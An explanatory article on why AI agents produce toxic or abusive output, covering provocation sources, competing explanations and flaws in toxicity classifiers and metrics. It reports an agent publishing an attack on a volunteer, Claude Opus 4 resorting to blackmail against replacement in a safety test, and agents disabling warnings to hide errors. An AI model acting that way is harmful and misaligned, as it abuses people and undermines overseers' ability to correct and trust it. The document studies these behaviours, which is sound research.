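# Where toxic and abusive output from AI agents comes from

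## What counts as toxic output and what counts as provocation

AI agents are programs in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses its own actions, such as posting on a forum, answering a message or editing a file. Companies and hobbyists run many of them, both among people and on social networks made only for agents. Some agents insult, threaten or demean the people and other agents they deal with. In February 2026, an agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on a volunteer who had rejected its code for a volunteer-run software project. A month earlier, Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, had told a user to get lost after they asked for help with some code.

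Accounts of toxic output from AI agents differ mainly over where the hostility starts. It might come from the model's training text, its instructions, chance in how it picks words, or the conversation it was in. Part of the disagreement is only about definitions, because people use "unprovoked" to mean different things and studies do not all define "toxic" the same way.

### Toxic and abusive output

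Toxic output is text that people or a specified classifier (a program that scores text for toxicity) judge to be rude, hateful, demeaning or threatening. Much of the research borrows a definition written for human comment sections. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, treats a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives that wording to language models that label comments, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applies it almost unchanged to text that models write. The definition fits agents imperfectly, because a discussion on a network of agents may include no people to drive away.

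*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) sorts other definitions of toxicity by scope. Narrow definitions require an attack on an identity such as race, religion or gender. Medium ones add insults, threats and profanity of any kind, and broad ones include anything rude or discouraging, even sarcasm that only makes sense in context. "Only an idiot would write this function" is toxic under the medium and broad definitions but not under the narrow one. When the task is to find toxicity in general, narrow definitions miss cases and broad ones flag too many, so a toxicity rate means little without the definition used to measure it.

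Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue against defining toxicity by text alone. The same slur can be an insult from a stranger, a joke between friends or a quotation in a complaint to a moderator. People who label data for toxicity disagree even about how to label "I don't like you". The paper instead treats toxicity as a property of an event in which someone reads a message in a particular setting, perceives a breach of the norms there, and feels stress as a result. An obscene message in Chinese would therefore score low on toxicity if its reader knew no Chinese.

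Measuring stress works better for people than for agents, since nobody knows how to measure it in a language model, if the idea applies at all. But Berezin and colleagues allow that an ordinary classifier can estimate one half of their definition, the breach of norms, if the researcher states which setting the norms come from. This is a workable compromise for studies of agents, though the score measures only how far a text departs from ordinary civility, not whether it hurt anyone.

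Abusive output is toxic output aimed at a particular person, group or agent. "You are garbage" is both toxic and abusive, while "This is all garbage", said of nothing in particular, is only toxic. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) separates abuse of a specific individual or entity from abuse of a whole category of people, and explicit abuse, which needs no interpretation, from implicit abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as an example of implicit abuse, though it contains no rude word. Both human labellers and programs have more trouble with implicit abuse, so counts of abusive output probably underrepresent it.

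*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "toxic proactivity" to describe agents that break ethical rules to finish a task or stay in operation, for example by switching off system warnings to hide an error. This sense of "toxic" has nothing to do with hostile language. Most of the ten models tested broke rules in this way in more than 65% of cases. That is a serious finding about manipulation, but it doesn't show how often agents insult people.

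### From language model to agent

A language model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. The same input can therefore produce a polite reply on one run and a rude one on another.

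The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a half-finished moisturizer review, which a pretrained model will complete as a reviewer plausibly would. It will likewise continue a flame war with more insults. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns this general predictor into something that answers questions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes harmful or insulting replies less likely. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* argues that the resulting helpful assistant is itself a kind of character, and that training produces human-like behaviour by default, without developers having to add it.

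An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions such as posting, replying or using tools, with little or no human input at each step. Tools are other programs the model can use, such as a web browser or a code editor. On each turn, the software gives the model some text, the model produces a reply or an action, and the result is added to the record that the next turn starts from. Many agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, follow what *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes as a "heartbeat". Every four hours or more, the agent becomes active, reads the site, either posts or does not, and becomes inactive again. Several agents that read and respond to one another's output form a multi-agent system.

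An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up and writes its instructions. Those instructions usually include a persona prompt, standing text that tells the model who it is and how to behave. Some platforms call this a backstory, a description or a soul file. A persona prompt changes the model's input but not its training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, ranks prompting as the weakest method. According to the lecture, prompting "gets shockingly far" but is not stable, whereas training builds the traits into the model itself.

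Memory is whatever an agent stores and later puts back into its own input, including transcripts, running summaries, notes and documents it has looked up. It changes the text the model receives but not the model itself. The persona prompt and memory can be the same file. The agent that attacked the volunteer in February ran on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reprints the agent's soul file. According to the file, the agent begins each session fresh, "these files *are* your memory", and the agent should update them as it goes.

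### Where provocation can come from

Provocation is something in an agent's input that invites hostility, whether or not the agent can take offence. It can enter at five points.

The most obvious source of toxic output is the operator's instructions. For example, someone might set up a football bot with the line "You despise Rovers fans and never let them forget it", and the bot then insults the first Rovers fan it meets. Instructions can also make an agent hostile without telling it to be. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents to imitate 1,186 real users of the social network X. Some agents received only a user's political leaning, and others received the user's name, biography and a sample of past tweets. The agents given more detail stayed closer to the user's politics and wrote more toxic replies, though nobody had told them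 to be rude.

A hostile user can also provoke an agent, as when a customer types "are you stupid, or just useless?" and a shop's agent insults the customer back. The provocation can also come from another agent. Suppose one agent posts that everybody who liked a certain film is brain-dead, and a second agent, with a mild persona prompt, calls the first one a moron. The second case differs because the exchange can keep itself going. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a multi-agent system the output of one model becomes the input of the next, so a small deviation can grow as it passes between models, even if each one behaves well on its own.

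An obstacle to the task is harder to classify. For example, a booking agent might ask a restaurant for a table, be told politely that the restaurant doesn't accept reservations from bots, and then post a review calling the manager a bigot. The refusal should still count as provocation because it creates a conflict, and hostile text is a familiar response to conflict. The attack in February followed such a refusal. A researcher who searches the input only for hostile words will misclassify the restaurant review as unprovoked.

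Finally, the provocation may lie in earlier input stored in memory. For example, a user might swear at a scheduling agent on Monday, and the agent might save the note "This user argues about everything". When the user politely asks to move a meeting on Thursday, the agent might sneer. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 200 pairs of simulated discussion threads. The first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive, and a model kept a running summary of the thread for later agents. The summaries of the hostile threads averaged only 0.085 on a toxicity classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and all fell below the usual cut-off of 0.5. An entry might read "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". Yet the replies that followed averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive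 threads.

Those agents also saw the message they were answering, which accounts for some of the gap. When that message was hidden and only the summary was visible, the gap in toxicity after clean-looking summaries was 0.097, and the average shift across all the later messages was 0.012. The influence of memory alone seems modest in this set-up, which used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Still, a hostile exchange can leave a trace in memory that a toxicity check misses, so an outburst that follows a clean score may still have been provoked.

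### What different observers can see

Unprovoked toxicity is toxic output with no provocation in the part of the input that the observer can see. Observers differ a good deal in how much they can see, so two of them can read their evidence correctly and still disagree about whether an output was provoked. Someone who reads only Thursday's messages will say that the agent sneered at Dana for no reason, but someone who has also read Monday's note will not.

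Outsiders who can read only public posts know the least about what provoked an agent. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network populated by agents, by pairing each comment (the response) with the post it answered (the stimulus). They call a toxic response "spontaneous" when the stimulus was not toxic, even though the agent may have read many toxic posts beforehand without commenting on them. They had no access to the agents' internal state, their memory or what they had seen, and acknowledge that unobserved exposure may explain some of the spontaneous responses.

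The persona prompts were available, and another language model checked whether they contained instructions to produce toxic content. About 68% of the toxic agents examined had no such instruction. The check defined "toxic" broadly, to include sexual content and conspiracy theories, so presumably well under 32% were explicitly told to be *hostile*. It also covered only explicit instructions. The February agent's soul file describes it as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". A check of this kind might well find no instruction to be toxic in that file.

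Outsiders cannot assume that an agent wrote a given post on Moltbook. For a time, an exposed database let people post as any agent. Li tried to distinguish human steering from autonomous posting by how regularly each account posted, reasoning that posts triggered by an agent's heartbeat would be more regularly timed than posts steered by a human. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to test, 36.7% fell into an ambiguous middle range.

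A company with full logs is much better placed to tell whether a user provoked an output, at least for its own product. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that the user in the Yuanbao case said the prompts had contained nothing improper, and shared screenshots and a screen recording. Tencent checked its logs and agreed. In its apology, as translated in EyeShenzhen (2026), Tencent said that "the user did nothing wrong to trigger this response" and that no member of staff had written it. The company attributed the reply to a rare malfunction of the model.

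This is stronger evidence than a screenshot, but it is incomplete. Tencent cleared the user of blame and ruled out a human author, but it did not publish the standing instructions or the full text the model had received. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), later said the insult occurred "despite no provocation", although Tencent had ruled out only provocation by the user. In a separate incident in February, Yuanbao replaced a New Year greeting with an obscenity after a man had asked for several changes to an image. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed this one on abnormal output during multi-turn interactions. Under that explanation, the preceding conversation played a role, even if nothing in it was hostile.

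Sometimes no one has the full log. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the attack on the volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, in *12th February 2026*, the public record consisted of a rejected code contribution and a link to the agent's blog post. That record suggests that the agent attacked Shambaugh because its code was rejected. The operator later came forward anonymously, released the soul file and denied having ordered the attack. The operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had been added to the file, which the agent was free to edit. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on, and the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had seen everything it did. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing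 as an agent. He had no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

Experimenters can change one input and rerun the whole interaction, which none of these observers did. Wang, Goyal and colleagues kept the opening post, the order of replies and the other agents' neutral instructions the same in both halves of each pair, and changed only the instructions of the first agent to reply. If the later agents become more hostile, the difference can be traced to that agent. With only a log, an observer can see every input but not which one mattered. However, the threads were short simulations, without the tools and long histories that agents have in use. Experimenters who control the input also don't control the training data. If they find toxic output after an entirely harmless prompt, they have ruled out provocation in that prompt but still have to explain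 why the model produced an insult.

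## The explanations on offer and what each predicts

There are six common explanations for why an AI agent insults someone. The model may be imitating hostile text from its training data, or playing a hostile character. It may be matching the tone of the conversation. It may have picked an unlikely rude word by chance and then written text that fits it. The agent may be putting pressure on someone who is blocking its task. Or a human may have written or steered the output. Several explanations can apply to the same insult, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the input, the temperature or the persona prompt.

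### Imitation of hostile training text

People are often rude online, and a model trained on their writing may produce rude text too. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of possible harms, argues that a model that predicts its training text well will reproduce the abuse in it, so on this view toxic output is a result of successful pretraining.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 replies to beginners on programming forums is contemptuous. A model that imitated those forums perfectly would give about one beginner in 200 an unprovoked contemptuous reply. The rate might be much lower on a gardening forum. A real model's rate could differ from the forum's because, according to the survey, models can also exaggerate small biases in their data.

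Imitation of the training data explains toxic output from a raw pretrained model better than it explains toxic output from a finished product. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chat agent without fine-tuning is liable to produce toxic text, and that further training reduces the problem. An explanation based on training data therefore also has to account for hostility that persists after safety training. One possible answer is that safety training covers only some situations, and in others the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

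### A hostile character

The internet contains writing by patient teachers and by trolls, and the most likely next word depends on who seems to be speaking. Shanahan and colleagues compare an agent's instructions to the opening of a script. The instructions describe a character, and the model continues with what that character would plausibly say. The conversation then adds to the description or overwrites it, so a user can "deliberately or unwittingly" draw the agent into a part its designers did not intend. The model learns these parts from novels, screenplays and interviews, whose stock characters include the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself.

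The agent does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but if the guesser gives up and asks a model for the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. In the same way, a polite opening is consistent with many characters, including some who turn nasty later. On this account, the model has no true self, so an insult doesn't reveal one.

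That paper dealt mainly with pretrained models and did not settle how well the idea would hold after fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to finished assistants. They argue that a pretrained model can play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they list Shanahan and colleagues among their predecessors.

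In their version, each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If developers train a model to slip security flaws into code, the Assistant should become more like a malicious person in general, because malicious people are more likely to do such things. An agent could then learn hostility from examples that contain no rude words. The evidence they cite includes a "toxic persona" pattern that other researchers found inside GPT-4o.

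The main weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to apply in hindsight, because someone can think of a character who would say almost any insult. When an assistant behaves unlike any plausible character, for instance by contradicting itself over a simple sum, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to play the part and failed. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They are also unsure how complete the theory is, and discuss whether the underlying network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to conceal them. Anthropic, where they work, calls the source of models' character traits "poorly understood" and gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a brief period sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

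The theory is more useful when it predicts that traits will appear together. A hostile character should stay hostile across topics until something in the text changes the character. A single insult in an otherwise friendly answer would count against the theory.

### Mirroring the conversation

A model computes each word from the text before it, so a hostile message makes a hostile reply more likely. People tend to treat others as they are treated, and *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* extends this principle of reciprocity to models. It calls the conflict between reciprocity and safety training the "AI moral dilemma".

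Bisconti and colleagues describe another route to mirroring. Training on people's preferences often rewards agreement over disagreement, so models learn to echo a user's beliefs and cues. The two routes lead to insults aimed at different people. If a user writes "my sister is a useless idiot", a model that returns the hostility insults the user and starts a quarrel, while a model that agrees insults the sister. A toxicity classifier might score the two replies similarly.

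Among agents, agreement may be the bigger worry. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) uses the term "toxic agreement" for agents repeating and amplifying one another's harmful content in a loop. It suggests that particular components inside a model may copy harmful words from another agent's message, in which case developers could damp those components without disrupting useful discussion. Bisconti and colleagues also expect the network's layout to matter, with dense connections spreading a deviation quickly and sparse ones slowing it down but making it harder for other agents to correct. Both papers are theoretical and don't test these mechanisms.

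The paired threads that Wang and colleagues simulated make the idea testable. Mirroring predicts that the later agents will be more toxic on average when the first responder is hostile. The comparison excludes the first responder's own messages because they would raise the average even if no other agent copied them.

Mirroring cannot explain how a fight starts, because the first hostile message has to come from somewhere else.

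### Chance in the choice of words

Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give in much this form:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here p_i is the probability of word i, z_i is its score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Every candidate gets a probability above zero, however small. The ratio of two words' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their scores.

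Suppose a hostile word scores 10 below a polite one. The hostile word is then about 0.0000006 times as likely as the polite one at a temperature of 0.7, 0.000045 times at 1 and 0.0013 times at 1.5. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 multiplies the ratio by about 2,000.

But an insult usually takes several words. If a model had to draw five hostile words in a row, each with a probability of 0.000045, the chance would be about 2 in 10,000 billion billion. The explanation works only if the first hostile word makes the next ones likelier. Holtzman and colleagues say that unlikely words can create a context that makes it hard for a model to return to normal text. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about tricks that force a reply to a harmful request to begin with "Sure". The opening suggests that the Assistant is complying, so the model continues as if it were. By the same logic, if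 chance produces a hostile first word, the model's training may lead it to continue in the same tone.

Many systems also discard unlikely words before they pick one. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked words whose combined probability reaches a chosen share, such as 95%. If the two words in the invented example were the only candidates, the polite one would exceed that share by itself at all three temperatures, so the software would never pick the hostile one.

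*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding words below a suitable probability cut-off can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero chance of appearing at that point in human text. That helps against gibberish, but people do write insults, so some may survive the cut-off.

Even very rare accidents happen regularly when enough people use a model. If one reply in ten million is abusive, a service that sends a billion replies a day will send 100 abusive ones. A developer who tested the same model on 10,000 prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. Tencent gave this kind of explanation for Yuanbao's insult, calling it "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", according to The Star.

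Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for the chance of at least one bad reply to n prompts: 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n), where p_i is the probability that prompt i draws a bad reply. They estimate each probability by running the same prompt many times, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the much larger number of prompts in real use. They developed the method for dangers such as chemical weapons advice and power-seeking, but the same arithmetic applies to insults.

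Even a very rare insult may depend on the prompt. An average of one insult in ten million responses could mean that every prompt carries the same tiny risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 has a 1% chance of drawing an insult and the others have none. Jones and colleagues say that risk often concentrates in a few prompts. When it does, chance is only part of the explanation, because something about those prompts matters, even if they contain no hostility.

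Rerunning the prompt helps to tell these cases apart. Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating a false statement several times. The answers should vary widely if the model made the statement up on the spot, and stay much the same if it learned the statement in training. The same method should work for insults. If most reruns produce the insult, chance is a poor explanation.

### A blocked goal

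An agent with a task may put pressure on whoever stands in its way. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. In one scenario, the model learned that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). Its only real options were to accept replacement or try blackmail, and it often chose blackmail. Such a threat is abusive even if it is politely worded. The attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who rejected an agent's code, could have a similar cause.

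The agent might make threats strategically, because it has worked out that they will help it reach its goal. This explanation predicts that it will threaten only people who can remove an obstacle to that goal, and will stop when threats can't help.

Alternatively, the agent might be following a familiar story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or other parts of training might have encouraged it. The third explanation, which the researchers favour, is that safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not prepare the model to act with tools, so it fell back on expectations from pretraining. The test reads like the start of a dramatic story, and science fiction has many such stories in which AIs behave badly. If this is right, an agent that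 meets an obstacle might lash out even when it has nothing to gain, because it is imitating a character in that kind of story.

A blocked goal explains threats better than insults, because a threat might change someone's mind, but insulting a volunteer is unlikely to get code accepted. The blackmail scenario was also unusually restrictive. An agent in ordinary use can generally ask again, try something else or give up. Fortune quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means". If this explanation is right, hostility should be most common when an agent has no other options left.

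### A human behind the output

Someone may write a message and pass it off as an agent's. Some internet users suspected that a person had written Yuanbao's insults, according to EyeShenzhen, but Tencent denied it. Perhaps more often, a person gets the model to write the hostile text. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) argues that users are the main source of toxicity in chats with models, because they write toxic messages and often ask for toxic replies. It places the triggers on a scale from spontaneous to demanded. A request for a speech by Hitler about Jews is at the demanded end, because a model can hardly fulfil it without writing toxic text.

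People can also create a false impression by choosing what to publish. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of insulting someone, a person who runs it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one insult. Anyone who sees only that insult will think the agent far more hostile than it is.

It is hard to test by experiment whether a human wrote the output, because a human can write anything after any input. Logs and access records are better evidence. Steering is easier to test, because the hostility should fall when the experimenter removes the instruction to be hostile.

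### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the agent that attacked Shambaugh may have run on a model that had learned from forums how aggrieved programmers write. Its soul file may have pushed it towards a combative character, and the rejection may have given that character a grievance. It may then have been chance that the agent wrote an angry blog post rather than a resigned comment.

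The explanations conflict when someone treats one of them as sufficient. Mirroring alone cannot produce an insult after a fully civil conversation, and chance alone should not produce the same insult on most reruns. If a human typed the text, none of the other explanations applies to it, though a human who only steers the agent still relies on what the model has learned. Experiments will therefore seldom identify a single cause, but they can estimate how much each one contributes.

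The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of all words closer together, so it makes a hostile word more common only where that word was unlikely to begin with, and less common where it was already the model's top choice.

| Explanation | Neutral input | Hostile input | Higher temperature | No persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
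| Imitation of training text | Some toxicity, mostly in settings where people are often rude | More toxicity, as in human quarrels | More toxicity where hostile words were unlikely, less where they were likely | Little change, unless the prompt resembled text that often precedes abuse |
| Hostile character | Toxicity across many topics if the character is hostile | More toxicity from a quarrelsome character, little from a patient one | A polite character slips more often; a hostile one may become less consistent | Less toxicity if the prompt described a hostile character, perhaps more if it described a polite one |
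| Mirroring | Almost none | A clear rise that follows the tone of the input | Looser matching of tone | No change if the conversation stays the same |
| Chance | Rare insults that seldom return on a rerun | The same low rate | A steep rise, unless a cut-off removes unlikely words | No consistent change |
| Blocked goal | None unless something obstructs the task, even politely | No rise unless the hostility obstructs the task | Little change | Less toxicity if the prompt supplied the goal |
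| Human author or steering | Whatever the human wants | Whatever the human wants | No change if a human typed the text | No change if a human typed the text; less toxicity if the human steered through the prompt |

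## How toxicity is measured across agent interactions

To test the competing explanations, researchers have to count toxic texts, often among more texts than anyone could read. Coppolillo and colleagues analysed about eight million English posts and comments from Chirper.ai, the social network populated by agents. At that scale, researchers score texts with software, mostly Perspective, Detoxify (which is open-source), or another language model as a judge.

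### How the programs score text

Perspective takes a short text and returns a score from 0 to 1. Its documentation, as quoted on GitHub, describes the score as a probability, so a 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). They reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real conversation. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to a known share of readers or degree of severity.

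Unitary, a content-moderation company, trained Detoxify on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. The people who labelled those comments used nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's, so agreement between the two programs is weak evidence that either is right. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, a page documenting the program, reports that one version scored 0.986 on Wikipedia comments, averaged over several kinds of toxicity. Roughly, this means that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The program therefore ranks these comments well, but the score doesn't show how many mistakes it makes at a particular threshold or how well it handles text written by agents.

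Detoxify will probably fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language, according to its makers' Scientific American article, *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. It also reacts strongly to single words. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7% for toxicity, and the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. An agent that cheerfully calls its own typo stupid could therefore count as toxic.

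Perspective has similar problems. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service also flags African-American English too often, and it scores an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. In experiments on persona prompts, giving an agent a dialect or a minority identity may therefore raise its score without making it any ruder.

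Perspective's accuracy depends on the task. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, justify using it by citing earlier research in which it did as well as three human labellers combined. But Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers compared it with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, its best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the uncivil texts and raises few false alarms.

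Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That is enough to cover most social media posts, but less than a tenth of the 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh would be scored.

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective, its toxicity-scoring model, over the years without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, though the text was the same. A difference in measured toxicity between an agent study from 2023 and one from 2026 could therefore come partly from changes to the scoring model.

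Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets its closure for December 31. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements of Hashemi and Macy or Nudo and colleagues, who both used the service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 existing datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with those scores, but they can't use the archive to score new posts by agents.

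A language model acting as a judge is more flexible because it can read a whole conversation and apply whatever definition of toxicity the researcher chooses. That definition depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish their prompts and settings.

Coppolillo and colleagues used one test for toxic instructions in persona prompts and another for toxic posts and comments. They scored the posts and comments with Detoxify, but had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the prompts using a definition that included conspiracy theories and did not mention insults or rudeness. Gemini might therefore flag a persona who believes the moon landings were faked and pass one who is "short-tempered and rude to everybody", while Detoxify would probably flag only what the second agent wrote. The researchers compared the results of these two tests to find that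 68% of toxic agents had no toxic instructions.

Using several judges can reduce each one's influence. To label posts by political leaning, Hashemi and Macy gave GPT-4o mini three personas (liberal, conservative and moderate) and took the majority vote. Two people decided the cases with no majority. A similar panel could label toxicity, although three copies of one model are likely to share some of its mistakes.

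### Fixed and percentile thresholds

To count toxic texts, a researcher has to choose a threshold score above which a text counts as toxic. Wang and colleagues use 0.5, as do Hashemi and Macy, while Nudo and colleagues use 0.6. A reply on Detoxify's GitHub page suggests starting at 0.7 and adjusting to suit the task. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real insults.

False alarms matter most when toxicity is rare. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 replies are toxic, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 288 replies, and 198 of those, more than two thirds, will be harmless.

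Coppolillo and colleagues label a text toxic if it scores above the 90th percentile of all the texts in their data, rather than above a fixed score. This sets the overall rate at 10% regardless of what the agents wrote, so a polite network and an abusive one would have the same rate if each were measured this way.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference on Chirper.ai. An earlier study of the site, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), found that over 97% of the content was non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5. If the same were true of the later data, at least 70% of the texts that the percentile rule labels toxic would score below 0.5. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods, but it suggests that many of the texts labeled toxic may be mild.

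A percentile threshold is still reasonable for some purposes. The scores have no fixed meaning, so their ranking may be more trustworthy than their values, and a ranking is enough to test whether the posts ranked most toxic draw the replies ranked most toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues say their findings hold at a threshold of 0.5, although they don't show those results. A percentile threshold cannot measure how toxic Chirper.ai is overall, or whether it is worse than another site.

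The problem comes from calculating the percentile from the same texts the researcher wants to judge. Nudo and colleagues avoid this in one of their measures. They gave each agent 30 tweets by the person it was imitating, then ranked the agent's reply against those tweets by toxicity. Because the tweets are separate from the replies, the result isn't fixed in advance. Every reply could be more toxic than all 30 tweets it is compared with, or less toxic than all of them.

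### Two rates for influenced and spontaneous toxicity

Once each text has a label, researchers can ask whether agents were answering something toxic. Ideally they would know everything an agent had read. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to infer this from which accounts each agent followed, but the result had no meaningful relation to what the agents liked or commented on. They therefore count only the posts that an agent answered. For each agent, they calculate two figures:

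ITRR = toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts answered

STRR = toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all toxic replies

ITRR stands for Influence-Driven Toxic Response Rate, and STRR for Spontaneous Toxic Response Rate. The names date from the second version of the paper.

An agent with an ITRR of 0.10 gave a toxic reply to one in ten of the toxic posts it answered. STRR is the share of an agent's toxic replies that followed harmless posts, so it depends heavily on how many harmless posts there were. It is easy to misread as the rate at which an agent gives toxic replies to harmless posts.

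Coppolillo and colleagues do not discuss this weakness. The following analysis of their formulas is not from their paper and uses invented agents. Suppose an agent answers 20 toxic posts and 180 non-toxic ones, and is toxic 10% of the time in both cases. Its ITRR is 0.10, because 2 of its 20 replies to toxic posts are toxic. Its STRR is 0.90, because 18 of its 20 toxic replies are to non-toxic posts. The tone of a post has no effect on this agent. Its STRR is high only because 90% of the posts it answered were non-toxic, but a reader could mistake the high score for a sign that the agent seldom needs provoking.

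| Invented agent | Toxic replies / toxic posts answered | Toxic replies / non-toxic posts answered | ITRR | STRR | Toxic reply rate after non-toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores tone | 2 / 20 | 18 / 180 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ignores tone, on a harsher site | 10 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reacts to hostility | 10 / 20 | 18 / 180 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Rarely hostile to anyone civil | 2 / 20 | 2 / 180 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

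Moving the first agent to a harsher site cuts its STRR from 0.90 to 0.50, even though its behavior doesn't change. It then has the same ITRR and STRR as the agent in the last row, yet it is nine times as likely to insult the author of a civil post. The agent that reacts to hostility is five times as likely to be toxic after a toxic post, but by its STRR, most of its toxicity still counts as spontaneous.

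Classifier mistakes can also look like spontaneous toxicity. If an agent that is never toxic answers the same 20 toxic and 180 non-toxic posts, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of its replies will flag 4 on average. Of those, 3.6 will be replies to non-toxic posts, so the agent will have an STRR of about 0.90.

STRR makes more sense in the setting it came from. Luceri, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence*, studied why people share links on Twitter. They compared links that a user shared after probably seeing someone else post them with links the user shared without any such exposure. Nobody can sensibly count all the links a person never saw, so it is natural to divide by the links the person shared. For agents, the missing number is available. Researchers know how many non-toxic posts an agent answered, so they can compare two ordinary rates:

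P(toxic reply | toxic post) and P(toxic reply | non-toxic post)

The first is ITRR, the probability of a toxic reply when the post was toxic. The second, shown in the last column of the table, is the probability of a toxic reply when the post was not toxic. For the agent that ignores tone, both are 0.10, so the toxicity of the post makes no difference. For the agent that reacts to hostility, the probability is 0.50 when the post was toxic and 0.10 when it was not.

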